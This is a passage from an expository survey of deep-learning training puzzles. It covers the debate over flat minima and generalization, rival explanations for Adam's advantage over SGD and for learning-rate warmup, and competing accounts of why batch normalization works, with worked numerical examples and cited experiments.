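| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
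| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches lowered test accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 points and made the solutions roughly 9 to 220 times sharper. Keskar and colleagues attributed this to noise, because a gradient computed from a few examples is noisy enough to knock the parameters out of a narrow valley and one computed from thousands is not. To check this, they saved a small-batch run after each of its 100 passes through the data and continued from every saved point with large batches. Continuing from early points led to sharp, inaccurate solutions, while continuing from later points led to flatter,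 more accurate ones, apparently because the small batches had already found a flat region.

Another result in the same paper fits the theory less well. When Keskar and colleagues trained on shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images, the large-batch networks roughly matched the small-batch ones in test accuracy. The deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, yet its large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 469. They took this to mean that augmenting the data this way was an incomplete remedy, but the result also shows that a sharp solution can generalize as well as a flat one.

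The gap may have come from too few updates rather than from the batch size itself. With batches of 5,000, a CIFAR-10 network gets 10 updates per pass through the data, compared with 196 for batches of 256. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes experiments that traced the gap to this shortage and removed it by adjusting the number of updates. The experiments leave open whether the extra updates helped by leading to flatter minima.

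### The rescaling argument

Six months after Keskar's paper, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that you can make a network as sharp as you like without changing its outputs. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so you can multiply all the weights in one layer by a positive number and divide the next layer's weights by the same number, and the two changes cancel.

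The smallest example has one weight in each layer, a and b, and outputs b × max(0, ax). Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit it exactly, and they give the same output for every possible input. At any solution with positive weights, the Hessian is

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | b² | 1 |
| b | 1 | a² |

and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). At (100, 0.01) it is about 10,000. Adding 0.01 to b raises the loss from zero to 0.00005 at the first setting and to 0.005 at the second, a hundred times as much. Since all three networks make identical predictions, their sharpness can't explain how well they generalize.

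Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick works at any minimum of such a network where the Hessian isn't zero. In deeper networks, it can often enlarge many of the Hessian's eigenvalues at once. Measuring the whole connected region of low loss, as the 1997 definition suggests, doesn't help either, because rescaling stretches that region without limit and its volume is infinite at every minimum. The 1997 algorithm used boxes, but rescaling also changes a box's volume unless the two layers have the same number of weights. Keskar's box was also vulnerable to rescaling, although Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar flaw in a second version of that measure that searched only random subspaces.

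The argument refutes the claim that sharpness in itself makes a network generalize badly, but it doesn't show that training ever reaches such lopsided settings. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends the link between sharpness and generalization on this ground, calling the counterexamples pathological and citing a strong correlation between sharpness and test error in practice.

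A better reply is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling doesn't change. Kwon and colleagues introduced one in 2021, called adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move only in proportion to its own size. In the example, raising b by 1% changes the output from 1 to 1.01 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). For the Hessian, this means multiplying each entry by the sizes of the two weights it refers to. Every entry is then 1 at both settings, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both.

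### Testing the correlation

By then, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues had compared more than 40 proposed measures of a network's complexity in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose seven settings, such as batch size, depth and learning rate, gave each three values, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for all 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, so that no measure could succeed merely by reflecting how well each network had fitted the training data.

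They scored each measure by its rank correlation with the generalization gap, which is 1 if the measure puts the networks in exactly the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance and −1 if it reverses the order. Parameter count scored −0.175, and a theoretical bound based on the norms of the layers scored −0.537, so networks with a worse bound usually generalized better. Keskar-style sharpness did best overall. The most successful version measured how far the weights could move, relative to their size, before training error reached 10%. It scored 0.484, so it ordered about three in four pairs of networks correctly.

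This is good evidence for a connection, but averages can hide failures. When only the amount of dropout varied (dropout randomly disables units during training), the best measure's correlation fell to 0.148, and a simpler sharpness measure had a correlation of −0.359. Jiang and colleagues also calculated that a useless measure that detected only a network's depth would score 0.362 overall. To look for such failures, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues tested 24 of these measures in many separate environments instead of averaging over them (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. On one of the two datasets, photographs of street numbers, many measures were fairly reliable once the worst tenth of environments was set aside. *Position* (2025) still argued that many generalization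 measures for deep learning are fragile.

All of these experiments used small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied transformers and measured adaptive sharpness, to which the rescaling objection does not apply. They tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest networks at least generalize well. Neither held in any setting they tried.

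Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative, depending on the version of the sharpness measure. The paper also tested 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on a much larger collection of images, most of them with further training on ImageNet. The flatter versions consistently did worse on unusual pictures such as sketches. For 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds, error rates on one set of tricky sentences ranged from about 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness was never above 0.04.

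To find out whether transformers or large datasets were responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues went back to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers. Among convolutional networks with the same data augmentation, flatter ones did generalize better. Across all 200 convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for the scale of the outputs. For transformers, it was −0.68 without this correction.

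The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Large learning rates make sharp minima unstable, so sharpness partly reflects the choice of rate. Large rates often help a network that starts from random weights, but if it starts from CLIP's weights, they can damage features that already work on unusual images, in which case the flatter network performs worse. Sharpness can therefore correlate with test error in either direction without causing it.

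### A method that works for disputed reasons

A more direct test is to lower sharpness deliberately and see whether generalization improves. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) proposed a way to do this. Each training step moves the parameters a short distance uphill, to approximately the nearby point with the highest loss, and calculates the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original parameters. This takes two gradient calculations per step instead of one. The method improved results on a range of tasks and set records on the CIFAR datasets, and later researchers found it particularly useful for image transformers.

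Its success seems to provide the causal evidence that the correlations could not, because the method intervenes on sharpness. But it also changes the whole course of training, so another of its effects could explain the success. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the relationship between flatness and generalization varies even among two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalization for some combinations of architecture and data. For others, some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness fail to find good ones. In a third group, such bad flat solutions also exist, but the algorithms still find solutions that generalize well, which flatness alone can't explain.

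It is also unclear which kind of sharpness the method needs to reduce. Foret and colleagues drew attention to a kind that is measured separately for each small group of examples, in the worst direction for that group, and later work also stressed that small groups matter. The original debate was about a different quantity, the curvature of the total loss. Researchers were still revising the method's implementation in 2026 (*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*).

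### Removing all the symmetries

Defenders of flatness can still argue that the 2023 tests used the wrong measure. Attention in a transformer depends on the product of two weight matrices, so multiplying the first by any invertible matrix can be offset by a change to the second. Adaptive sharpness accounts for rescaling but not for this mixing. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) describes recent arguments that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers must also remove these richer symmetries.

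The remedy is to treat all parameter settings related by such a symmetry as a single point. In the two-weight example, every positive pair with a product of 1 becomes one point, and the loss depends only on the product, with a curvature of 1. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) does this for simple networks, but lists numerically stable estimates for more general shallow ones as an unsolved problem. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves that if stochastic gradient descent is stable at a solution that fits every training example, the solution must be flat in this corrected sense. It also proves that the network's output then changes only gradually with its input, which implies a bound on generalization.

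These results answer Dinh's objection more completely than adaptive sharpness did, but they don't remove a difficulty that Andriushchenko and colleagues found in a very simple model. Each of the model's coefficients is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness under random changes is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than one with (2, 2, 2, 2) (4 against 8), but sharper in the worst case (4 against 2). The average is the better guide if the true pattern involves only a few inputs, and the worst case is better if it involves many. Neither measure changes when the weights are rescaled, so invariance to rescaling is no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the data, and nobody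 knows how to make that choice for photographs or text.

The debate has lasted in large part because the definition of flatness has kept changing. It has meant the volume of a region, the highest loss in a box, an eigenvalue of the Hessian, and a curvature with the symmetries removed. Each change had a good reason, but each also let researchers keep the hypothesis after it had failed a test.

The phenomenon was first reported in 1997, or 1995 counting an earlier conference paper, with the description-length argument as a candidate explanation. Keskar's paper brought it recognition in September 2016. By 2023, 26 years after the 1997 paper and about seven after recognition, there was a model explanation for some two-layer networks. As of October 2026, no tested explanation predicts in general when flatness will help in realistic networks, and no explanation is settled. The case is therefore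 censored at 29 years from the 1997 report and ten from recognition.

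## Adam and learning rate warmup: recipes used before they were understood

Engineers usually train large language models with Adam, an algorithm that scales the step separately for each parameter, and almost never with plain stochastic gradient descent. They also use warmup, which means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over the first few hundred or few thousand steps. Both recipes became standard before anyone could explain why they worked. Researchers have since proposed several explanations for each and have tested many of them directly, since a training algorithm is easy to alter.

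### What Adam computes

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, built the algorithm on two running averages for each parameter. If g is the parameter's gradient at step t, the averages are

m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

The average m smooths the gradient, and with the recommended β₁ of 0.9 it mostly reflects the last ten or so steps. The average v measures how large the gradient usually is, regardless of its sign, and with β₂ at 0.999 it reaches back about a thousand steps. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early in training. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t. It then uses the corrected values, m̂ and v̂, to update the parameter:

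new parameter = old parameter − η × m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

Dividing by √v̂ cancels the scale of the gradient. A parameter whose gradient stays at 5 and one whose gradient stays at 0.0005 both move by η at every step. Gradient descent would move the first parameter 10,000 times as far as the second. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ stays near zero while √v̂ does not, so the parameter barely moves.

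Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam converges on convex (bowl-shaped) losses as long as the learning rate shrinks over time. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), first presented at a conference in 2018, showed that one step of the proof is false. The proof assumes that the effective step size, η/√v, never grows. But the influence of old gradients on v fades, so v shrinks after a rare large gradient and the effective step size rises.

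Their counterexample has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1, and gradients that repeat in a cycle such as 3, −1, −1. These add up to +1 per cycle, so the best value of x is −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the gradient of 3 moves x by about 1.05η toward −1, but the next two gradients together move it about 1.73η toward +1. Adam therefore ends at +1, the worst possible value. Reddi and colleagues proved that Adam fails on some problem of this kind for any fixed β₁ and β₂ in the range engineers use. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the largest v so far, so the effective step cannot grow. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, then found an error in AMSGrad's proof as well and supplied a new proof.

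These discoveries had little effect on practice. According to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026), Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though Adam's guarantees are weaker. Engineers never had much reason to rely on the proof, because it assumed convex losses and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Kingma and Ba had noted this and offered experiments instead, in which Adam often did better than other methods.

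### The noise hypothesis

Convolutional image classifiers usually train about as well with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which in these comparisons includes momentum) as with Adam, but transformers that process text train much worse with SGD. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, attributed the difference to noise in the gradients. They measured how much mini-batch gradients differed from the full gradient in BERT, a transformer language model, and in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. The errors clustered around a typical size in ResNet-50 but were heavy-tailed in BERT, meaning that a few were very large. The estimated variance of BERT's errors had not settled even after nearly ten million samples.

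One enormous gradient error can throw SGD far off course. Zhang and colleagues proved that SGD can fail under such noise even on a parabola, and that clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set length, restores convergence. In practice, clipping alone did not close the gap with Adam. A version that clipped each parameter separately, using a limit that adapted during training, did better than Adam on BERT. This fits the noise hypothesis, but treating each parameter separately might have helped for some other reason.

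Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis directly in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* by computing every gradient over the whole training set, which removes the noise. They used two image tasks and three language tasks, and tuned the step size separately for each batch size. On the language tasks, the gap between Adam and SGD was at least as large without noise as with it. Adam made more progress per step as batches grew, while SGD stopped improving beyond a certain batch size.

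The same experiments gave a clue to what Adam was doing. Sign descent moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient to choose the direction. Adam reduces to this rule when β₁, β₂ and ε are zero. Sign descent did badly with small batches, but with full batches and momentum it closed most of the gap with Adam. Kunstner and colleagues say that this indicates how Adam succeeds rather than why. The result also doesn't show that noise is harmless in small-batch training, and theorists are still working on that question. *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) describes the reason for the strong performance of adaptive methods under such noise as largely unclear.

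### Rare words and uneven curvature

In 2024 two teams proposed properties of the loss that would favour sign-like steps. The first comes from word frequency. A few words are very common, but thousands of rare words together make up a large share of any text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) grouped the words in a training text by frequency and tracked the loss for each group. SGD made little or no progress on the rare words, while Adam made progress on every group.

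They explain this with a simplified loss that has one parameter w per word and sums w²/2 over the words, weighted by frequency. Suppose one word makes up half the text and another one-thousandth of it, and both parameters start at 1. The curvature for the common word is 0.5, so gradient descent is unstable at rates above 4. A rate of 2 brings the common word's parameter to zero in one step but multiplies the rare word's by 0.998 per step, so after 100 steps it is still about 0.82. No single rate suits both words, whereas sign descent with steps of 0.01 brings both parameters to zero in 100 steps because it ignores the frequencies.

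Kunstner and colleagues then produced the gap between Adam and gradient descent in networks where it is normally small. On the MNIST digits, both methods drive the loss of a convolutional network to zero. The researchers added about 10,000 classes of five images each, which they made by stamping a barcode in the corner of existing images. Gradient descent then made almost no progress on the rare classes, which held half the data, while Adam learned both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD. The researchers did not claim that class imbalance is the whole cause of the gap, and they built datasets with rare classes on which gradient descent was still fast.

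Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, looked instead at the network's design. A convolutional network repeats similar layers, while a transformer combines several kinds of parameter block. The Hessians of the two kinds of network looked much alike as a whole, but differed when the researchers calculated the eigenvalues for each block separately. The spread of curvature was similar across the blocks of a convolutional network but very different across those of a transformer, and SGD uses one learning rate for all of them.

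They turned this difference into a score that can be calculated before training. The score was about 0.1 for the convolutional networks, 53 for BERT, 83 for the language model GPT-2 and 286 for an image transformer. SGD generally fell further behind Adam as the score rose. MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, scored 35, and SGD did worse than Adam on it too. In a small network on MNIST, rescaling the layers to make their curvatures less alike made SGD perform progressively worse.

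A later analysis, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), gives convergence rates for this account on quadratic losses. Suppose the curvatures run from 1 to 2 in one block and from 1,000 to 2,000 in another. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest overall, which is 2,000 here, while Adam's rate depends on the largest ratio within any one block, which is 2.

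### More than sign descent

If Adam were only a form of sign descent, a simpler algorithm could replace it. Orvieto and Gower (2025) tested this by training more than 1,300 language models (*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*). The table gives results for models with 160 million parameters, with each algorithm tuned separately. Perplexity measures error on held-out text, and lower is better.

| Algorithm | Perplexity |
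|---|---|
| Adam | 21.86 |
| Sign descent with momentum | 23.23 |
| RMSprop (Adam without momentum) | 27.04 |
| Sign descent | 36.78 |
| SGD with clipping | 37.76 |
| SGD | 53.62 |

Sign descent with momentum closed 96% of the gap between SGD and Adam. But Adam reached the same perplexity with three-quarters of the training budget, a large saving for big models.

Orvieto and Gower also found that setting β₁ equal to β₂ costs almost nothing, and this suggests where the remaining 4% comes from. With equal settings, m and v average the same gradients with the same weights, so v equals m² plus the variance of those gradients. Ignoring ε, the size of Adam's step is then

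η / √(1 + variance / m²)

With no variance, the step is η, as in sign descent. If the variance is nine times m², the step is about 0.32η. Adam therefore behaves like sign descent with momentum, except that it takes shorter steps for parameters whose recent gradients vary.

### The 2026 comparison

None of these accounts predicted that SGD would catch up with Adam as batches became very small. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports this result in experiments on transformer language models, where SGD could even overtake Adam. So gradient noise does matter, but more noise reduces Adam's advantage, which is the opposite of the 2019 hypothesis.

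Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested the rival explanations together on text, images, molecules and human DNA, tuning the learning rate and momentum for both algorithms. Each proposed cause failed in at least one setting. The gap remained when they replaced a language model's attention with convolutions, so attention isn't necessary for it. Rare words aren't necessary either, since SGD trailed Adam by about 11% on DNA split into five symbols, nearly all equally common. When they repeated one of the 2024 experiments on imbalanced images with a more modern transformer and gradient clipping, the gap shrank by 93%. On a large image dataset, an image transformer trained better with SGD than with Adam, even though its blocks differ in kind.

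They also converted ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and trained each version on the same images.

| Network | SGD's final loss compared with Adam's |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.0% lower |
| With layer normalization | 7.3% lower |
| With GELU units as well | 0.5% higher |
| With depthwise convolutions as well | 11.9% higher |
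| ConvNeXt | 15.5% higher |

Layer normalization rescales the signals within each example, GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and depthwise convolutions filter each channel of the image separately. No single change explains the whole reversal.

In nearly every setting, SGD did better with small batches and Adam with large ones, and the batch size at the crossover depended on both the data and the network. Zhang and colleagues derived this pattern from known upper bounds on the convergence of two simpler algorithms, which stand in for Adam and SGD. For a quadratic loss with d parameters and no interaction between them, which bound is better depends on the sum of the curvatures divided by the largest. If this ratio is above the cube root of d, the bound is better for SGD at every batch size. If it is below, the bound is better for Adam, either at every batch size or above some crossover.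 With 1,000 parameters, the cube root is 10. If all the curvatures are equal, the ratio is 1,000, so the bound is better for SGD. If one curvature is 100 and the other 999 are 0.1, the ratio is about 2, so the bound is better for Adam when batches are large enough.

The model is useful because it combines curvature and noise in one formula, but the test of it is weak. The model allows SGD to win everywhere, Adam to win everywhere, or the lead to pass from SGD to Adam, and it rules out only a lead that passes from Adam to SGD. Zhang and colleagues also assigned networks to these cases based on the results of the training runs. A stronger test would be to measure the curvatures and noise first and then predict the crossover.

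Simon and colleagues are optimistic about a theory of deep learning, but they list the choice of training algorithm among its open problems. They call it "fundamentally unclear" why some algorithms work better than others, and their question includes Muon, a newer alternative to Adam.

### Warmup

Two 2017 papers made warmup standard. Priya Goyal and colleagues used it to train an image classifier with SGD on batches of 8,192 images, and Ashish Vaswani and colleagues used it with Adam in the paper that introduced the transformer. The transformer recipe raises the learning rate linearly for 4,000 steps and then slowly lowers it. Without warmup, both kinds of training could become unstable at the learning rates that later worked best.

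Liyuan Liu and colleagues (2019) argued that Adam needs warmup because its second average, v̂, is unreliable early in training. At the first step v̂ comes from a single gradient, so m̂/√v̂ is 1 or −1, and every parameter moves by the full learning rate even if its gradient is almost pure noise. For some time afterwards, v̂ is still based on few samples. In their account, warmup keeps steps small until v̂ settles, and they designed a version of Adam that corrects for the early variance. But Goyal's image classifier was trained with SGD, which has no such average, so this account can't explain why it needed warmup.

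Ruibin Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that the placement of layer normalization is one reason transformers need warmup. The original transformer applies it after adding each block's output to its input, and they proved that this makes the gradients near the output layer large at the start of training. With the normalization inside each block, the gradients are well behaved, and the transformers trained to comparable results without warmup. This is strong evidence because moving one component removed the need for warmup, but it concerns only one architecture.

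Sharpness gives a more general explanation. As on the parabola, a learning rate is too high when it exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness, and many networks start out very sharp. Suppose the loss is x⁴/4, whose gradient is x³ and whose curvature is 3x², so the curvature falls as training proceeds. If x starts at 5 and the learning rate is 0.1, gradient descent takes x to −7.5, then 34.7, then about −4,100. Suppose instead that the rate starts at 0.01 and rises by 0.01 per step.

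| Step | x before the step | Curvature | Highest stable rate | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 75.0 | 0.027 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 42.2 | 0.047 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 21.8 | 0.092 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 13.3 | 0.150 | 0.04 |

By the fourth step, the rate of 0.1 that made the first run diverge is below the threshold.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness in many real networks and found that warmup moves training out of sharp regions into flatter ones, where training can use a higher learning rate. They found that better initialization and normalization solve the same problem, which would explain why moving layer normalization made warmup unnecessary. Dayal Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli (2024) confirmed for both SGD and Adam that most of the benefit of warmup comes from making higher learning rates usable. They used this finding to choose the starting rate, which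 shortened warmup and sometimes made it unnecessary. They also found that changing the starting value of Adam's second average gives benefits similar to warmup's, which connects Liu's observation about the early steps to the sharpness explanation.

Theorists have since proved that warmup can speed up convergence. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) assumes that curvature is at most a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum, and reports that common networks satisfy this early in training. Under this assumption, the best learning rate rises as the loss falls, and the paper proves that such a schedule converges faster than a fixed rate. In its experiments on language and image models, the schedule could match a tuned linear warmup with only one number to set. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (Liu, Ge and colleagues,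 2025) makes a related assumption and proves that in special cases the speed-up can grow in proportion to the number of training steps. Both proofs cover gradient descent more fully than they cover Adam on a transformer.

Most schedules lower the learning rate again later, and a parabola with noisy gradients shows why. If the learning rate is η, the curvature is a and the gradient noise has variance σ², the average squared distance from the minimum settles at ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)). With a and σ² both equal to 1, this is 0.053 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.005 at a rate of 0.01. The lower rate therefore ends about three times closer to the minimum but takes about ten times as many steps to get there, so it is better to start high and finish low. In the 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, language models trained with Adam consistently reached a lower loss when the rate switched from constant to falling.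 The formula doesn't predict how much lower, because a language model has no single curvature or noise level.

### Working recipes and the pressure to explain them

An engineer can choose a warmup length by trying three and keeping the best. An explanation of warmup helps the engineer only if it gives a better answer than these trials, or gives an answer with less work. The history of Adam's convergence proof fits this pattern, since neither the error in the proof nor its repair changed which optimizer most people used.

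A recipe's success can also make it harder to explain. In 2023, Kunstner and colleagues reported that some researchers suspected Adam and network designs had evolved together. If designers test new networks with Adam and discard those that train badly, the remaining designs will suit Adam, and its success will be partly due to this selection. The conversion of ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt is consistent with this, because several modern components each shifted the advantage towards Adam, but it doesn't show why designers chose those components.

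The pressure to explain these methods grew when training became expensive. Adam stores two extra numbers for every parameter, and Orvieto and Gower mention that one result of larger models was a search for methods that use less memory. Most of the experiments that distinguished between the rival explanations date from 2023 or later, when a small improvement in a training algorithm could save a great deal of money. High training costs also make the research difficult. Orvieto and Gower used about 10,000 hours of processor time on models that were small by the standards of 2025, and they note that most academic groups cannot run such studies.

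Adam's advantage on neural networks was first reported in December 2014. The heavy-tailed noise paper of December 2019 identified the puzzle of its advantage on transformers and proposed an explanation. Explanations based on simplified models followed in February 2024, nine years after the first report and four after the puzzle was recognized. Individual tests have succeeded in particular settings, but as of October 2026 no tested explanation predicts which algorithm will perform better across realistic networks. None is settled, nearly 12 years after the first report and nearly seven after the puzzle was recognized.

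The two 2017 recipes count here as the first report of warmup, and Liu's 2019 paper counts as its recognition. That paper also gave a candidate explanation. In 2020, Xiong's analysis gave a model explanation and a successful test for one transformer design. The broader sharpness account became a tested explanation in 2024, seven years after the recipes and five after recognition. It is not yet settled, since both 2025 theory papers still describe warmup as incompletely understood. The lag to a settled explanation is therefore at least nine years from the first report and at least seven from recognition.

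## Batch normalization: a decade of unsettled explanation

Batch normalization is another technique that engineers adopted before anyone understood it. It rescales the signals inside a network during training. Layer normalization, which transformers use, is a later variant. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the technique and offered an explanation of why it works. Three years later, other researchers found strong evidence against that explanation, and several alternatives have since been proposed.

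Before a unit applies its nonlinear operation, it computes one number, z, for each example in the mini-batch. Batch normalization replaces z with

γ × (z − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can undo the normalization if that lowers the loss. If a unit's values for four examples are 3, 9, 11 and 17, their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Multiplying by γ = 2 and adding β = 1 gives outputs of −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8.

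Each example's output therefore depends on the rest of its batch. If the last example had given 5 instead of 17, the normalized value for the 9 would have been 0.63 instead of −0.2. Once trained, the network replaces the batch statistics with fixed averages collected during training.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on an Inception network with 13.6 million parameters, which they trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

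| Network | Starting learning rate | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With other changes as well | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Same, with a higher rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline claim of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. For that run, Ioffe and Szegedy also removed dropout, cut weight decay to a fifth of its original value and lowered the learning rate faster during training. Normalization alone reduced the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. But the original network could not have used the higher learning rate, because its parameters overflowed at 0.0075.

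### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up to a reduction in internal covariate shift, their term for the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs as training alters the earlier layers. A layer that has adapted to inputs averaging 10 has to adapt again if an update to earlier layers moves the average to 14. Normalization holds the mean and variance of those inputs steady. As evidence, they plotted the inputs to one typical unit in a small digit classifier. These inputs varied much less with normalization.

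Other researchers soon took this explanation for granted. For example, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) offered a different way to remove the same shift. Then in December 2017, Ali Rahimi used an award speech at NIPS (now NeurIPS) to complain that machine learning had become "alchemy", and gave batch normalization as one of his examples. He said it "works amazingly well" but "we know almost nothing about it", as quoted in UBC MLRG's university slides *Batch Normalization* (2021).

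Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong, and argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht wrote that they had used the word to describe a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. A 2019 paper on the theory of batch normalization credits Rahimi's speech with prompting much of the theoretical work that followed.

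Within six months, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the covariate-shift explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after each normalization layer, changing the noise's mean and variance at every training step so that each layer's inputs kept shifting. If batch normalization helped by stabilizing these inputs, the noise should have removed the benefit. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalized one, and much better than a network without normalization, even though its inputs were less stable than the unnormalized network's.

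The same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. That comparison is less informative than it looks, because each normalization step removes much of the shift added before it, while in the unnormalized network the shift can build up from layer to layer. But the main result doesn't depend on this comparison.

Santurkar and colleagues then tried a broader definition of the shift, which measures how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers are updated first. By this measure, normalization often made the shift worse. In a 25-layer linear network, normalization made the gradients before and after the update almost unrelated, whereas they were nearly identical without it. The normalized network still trained far better. Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) observe in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that the original definition is too vague to falsify easily,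 so a defender could propose yet another.

The explanation still appears in papers published after these tests. *DeepVoid* (2025), an astronomy paper, gives it as the reason for using batch normalization, and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends the method when a network's input distribution shifts substantially during training.

### A smoother loss

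Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother. When they moved along the gradient from a point early in training, the gradient changed up to about a hundred times less in the normalized network than in the unnormalized one. Training can take larger steps when the gradient stays accurate over a longer distance. Other ways of normalizing, which didn't control the distribution of layer inputs, helped training about as much and smoothed the loss to a similar degree.

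They supported this with theorems comparing a network with and without one normalization layer. If σ is the standard deviation of a unit's values over the batch and γ is the layer's learned scale, adding the layer makes the gradient of the loss with respect to those values at most γ/σ times as large. With σ = 10 and γ = 1, the gradient is at most a tenth of its former size.

But real networks have many normalization layers, and *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) showed that stacking them can have the opposite effect. The paper analysed very wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). With ReLU units and large batches, the squared size of the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 with each layer it passes back through, so over 50 layers the gradient itself becomes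 more than 10,000 times larger. Changing the initial weights or the type of unit can't prevent this growth, although nearly linear units reduce it. Experiments confirmed that very deep networks of this kind fail to train.

This contradicts the 2015 paper's conjecture that normalization would keep gradients about the same size from layer to layer. It may also be relevant to *DeepVoid*. The astronomers found that normalizing every block of their network made its gradients explode, while normalizing every other block helped.

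Santurkar and colleagues also claimed to have proved that normalization places the starting weights closer to a solution. *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025) disputes this smaller part of the theory.

### Larger learning rates

Bjorck and colleagues tested whether batch normalization helps by allowing higher learning rates. They trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With batch normalization, the network trained in 165 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, they had to lower the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes and ended with lower accuracy. When they also trained the normalized network at 0.0001, its advantage in test accuracy disappeared.

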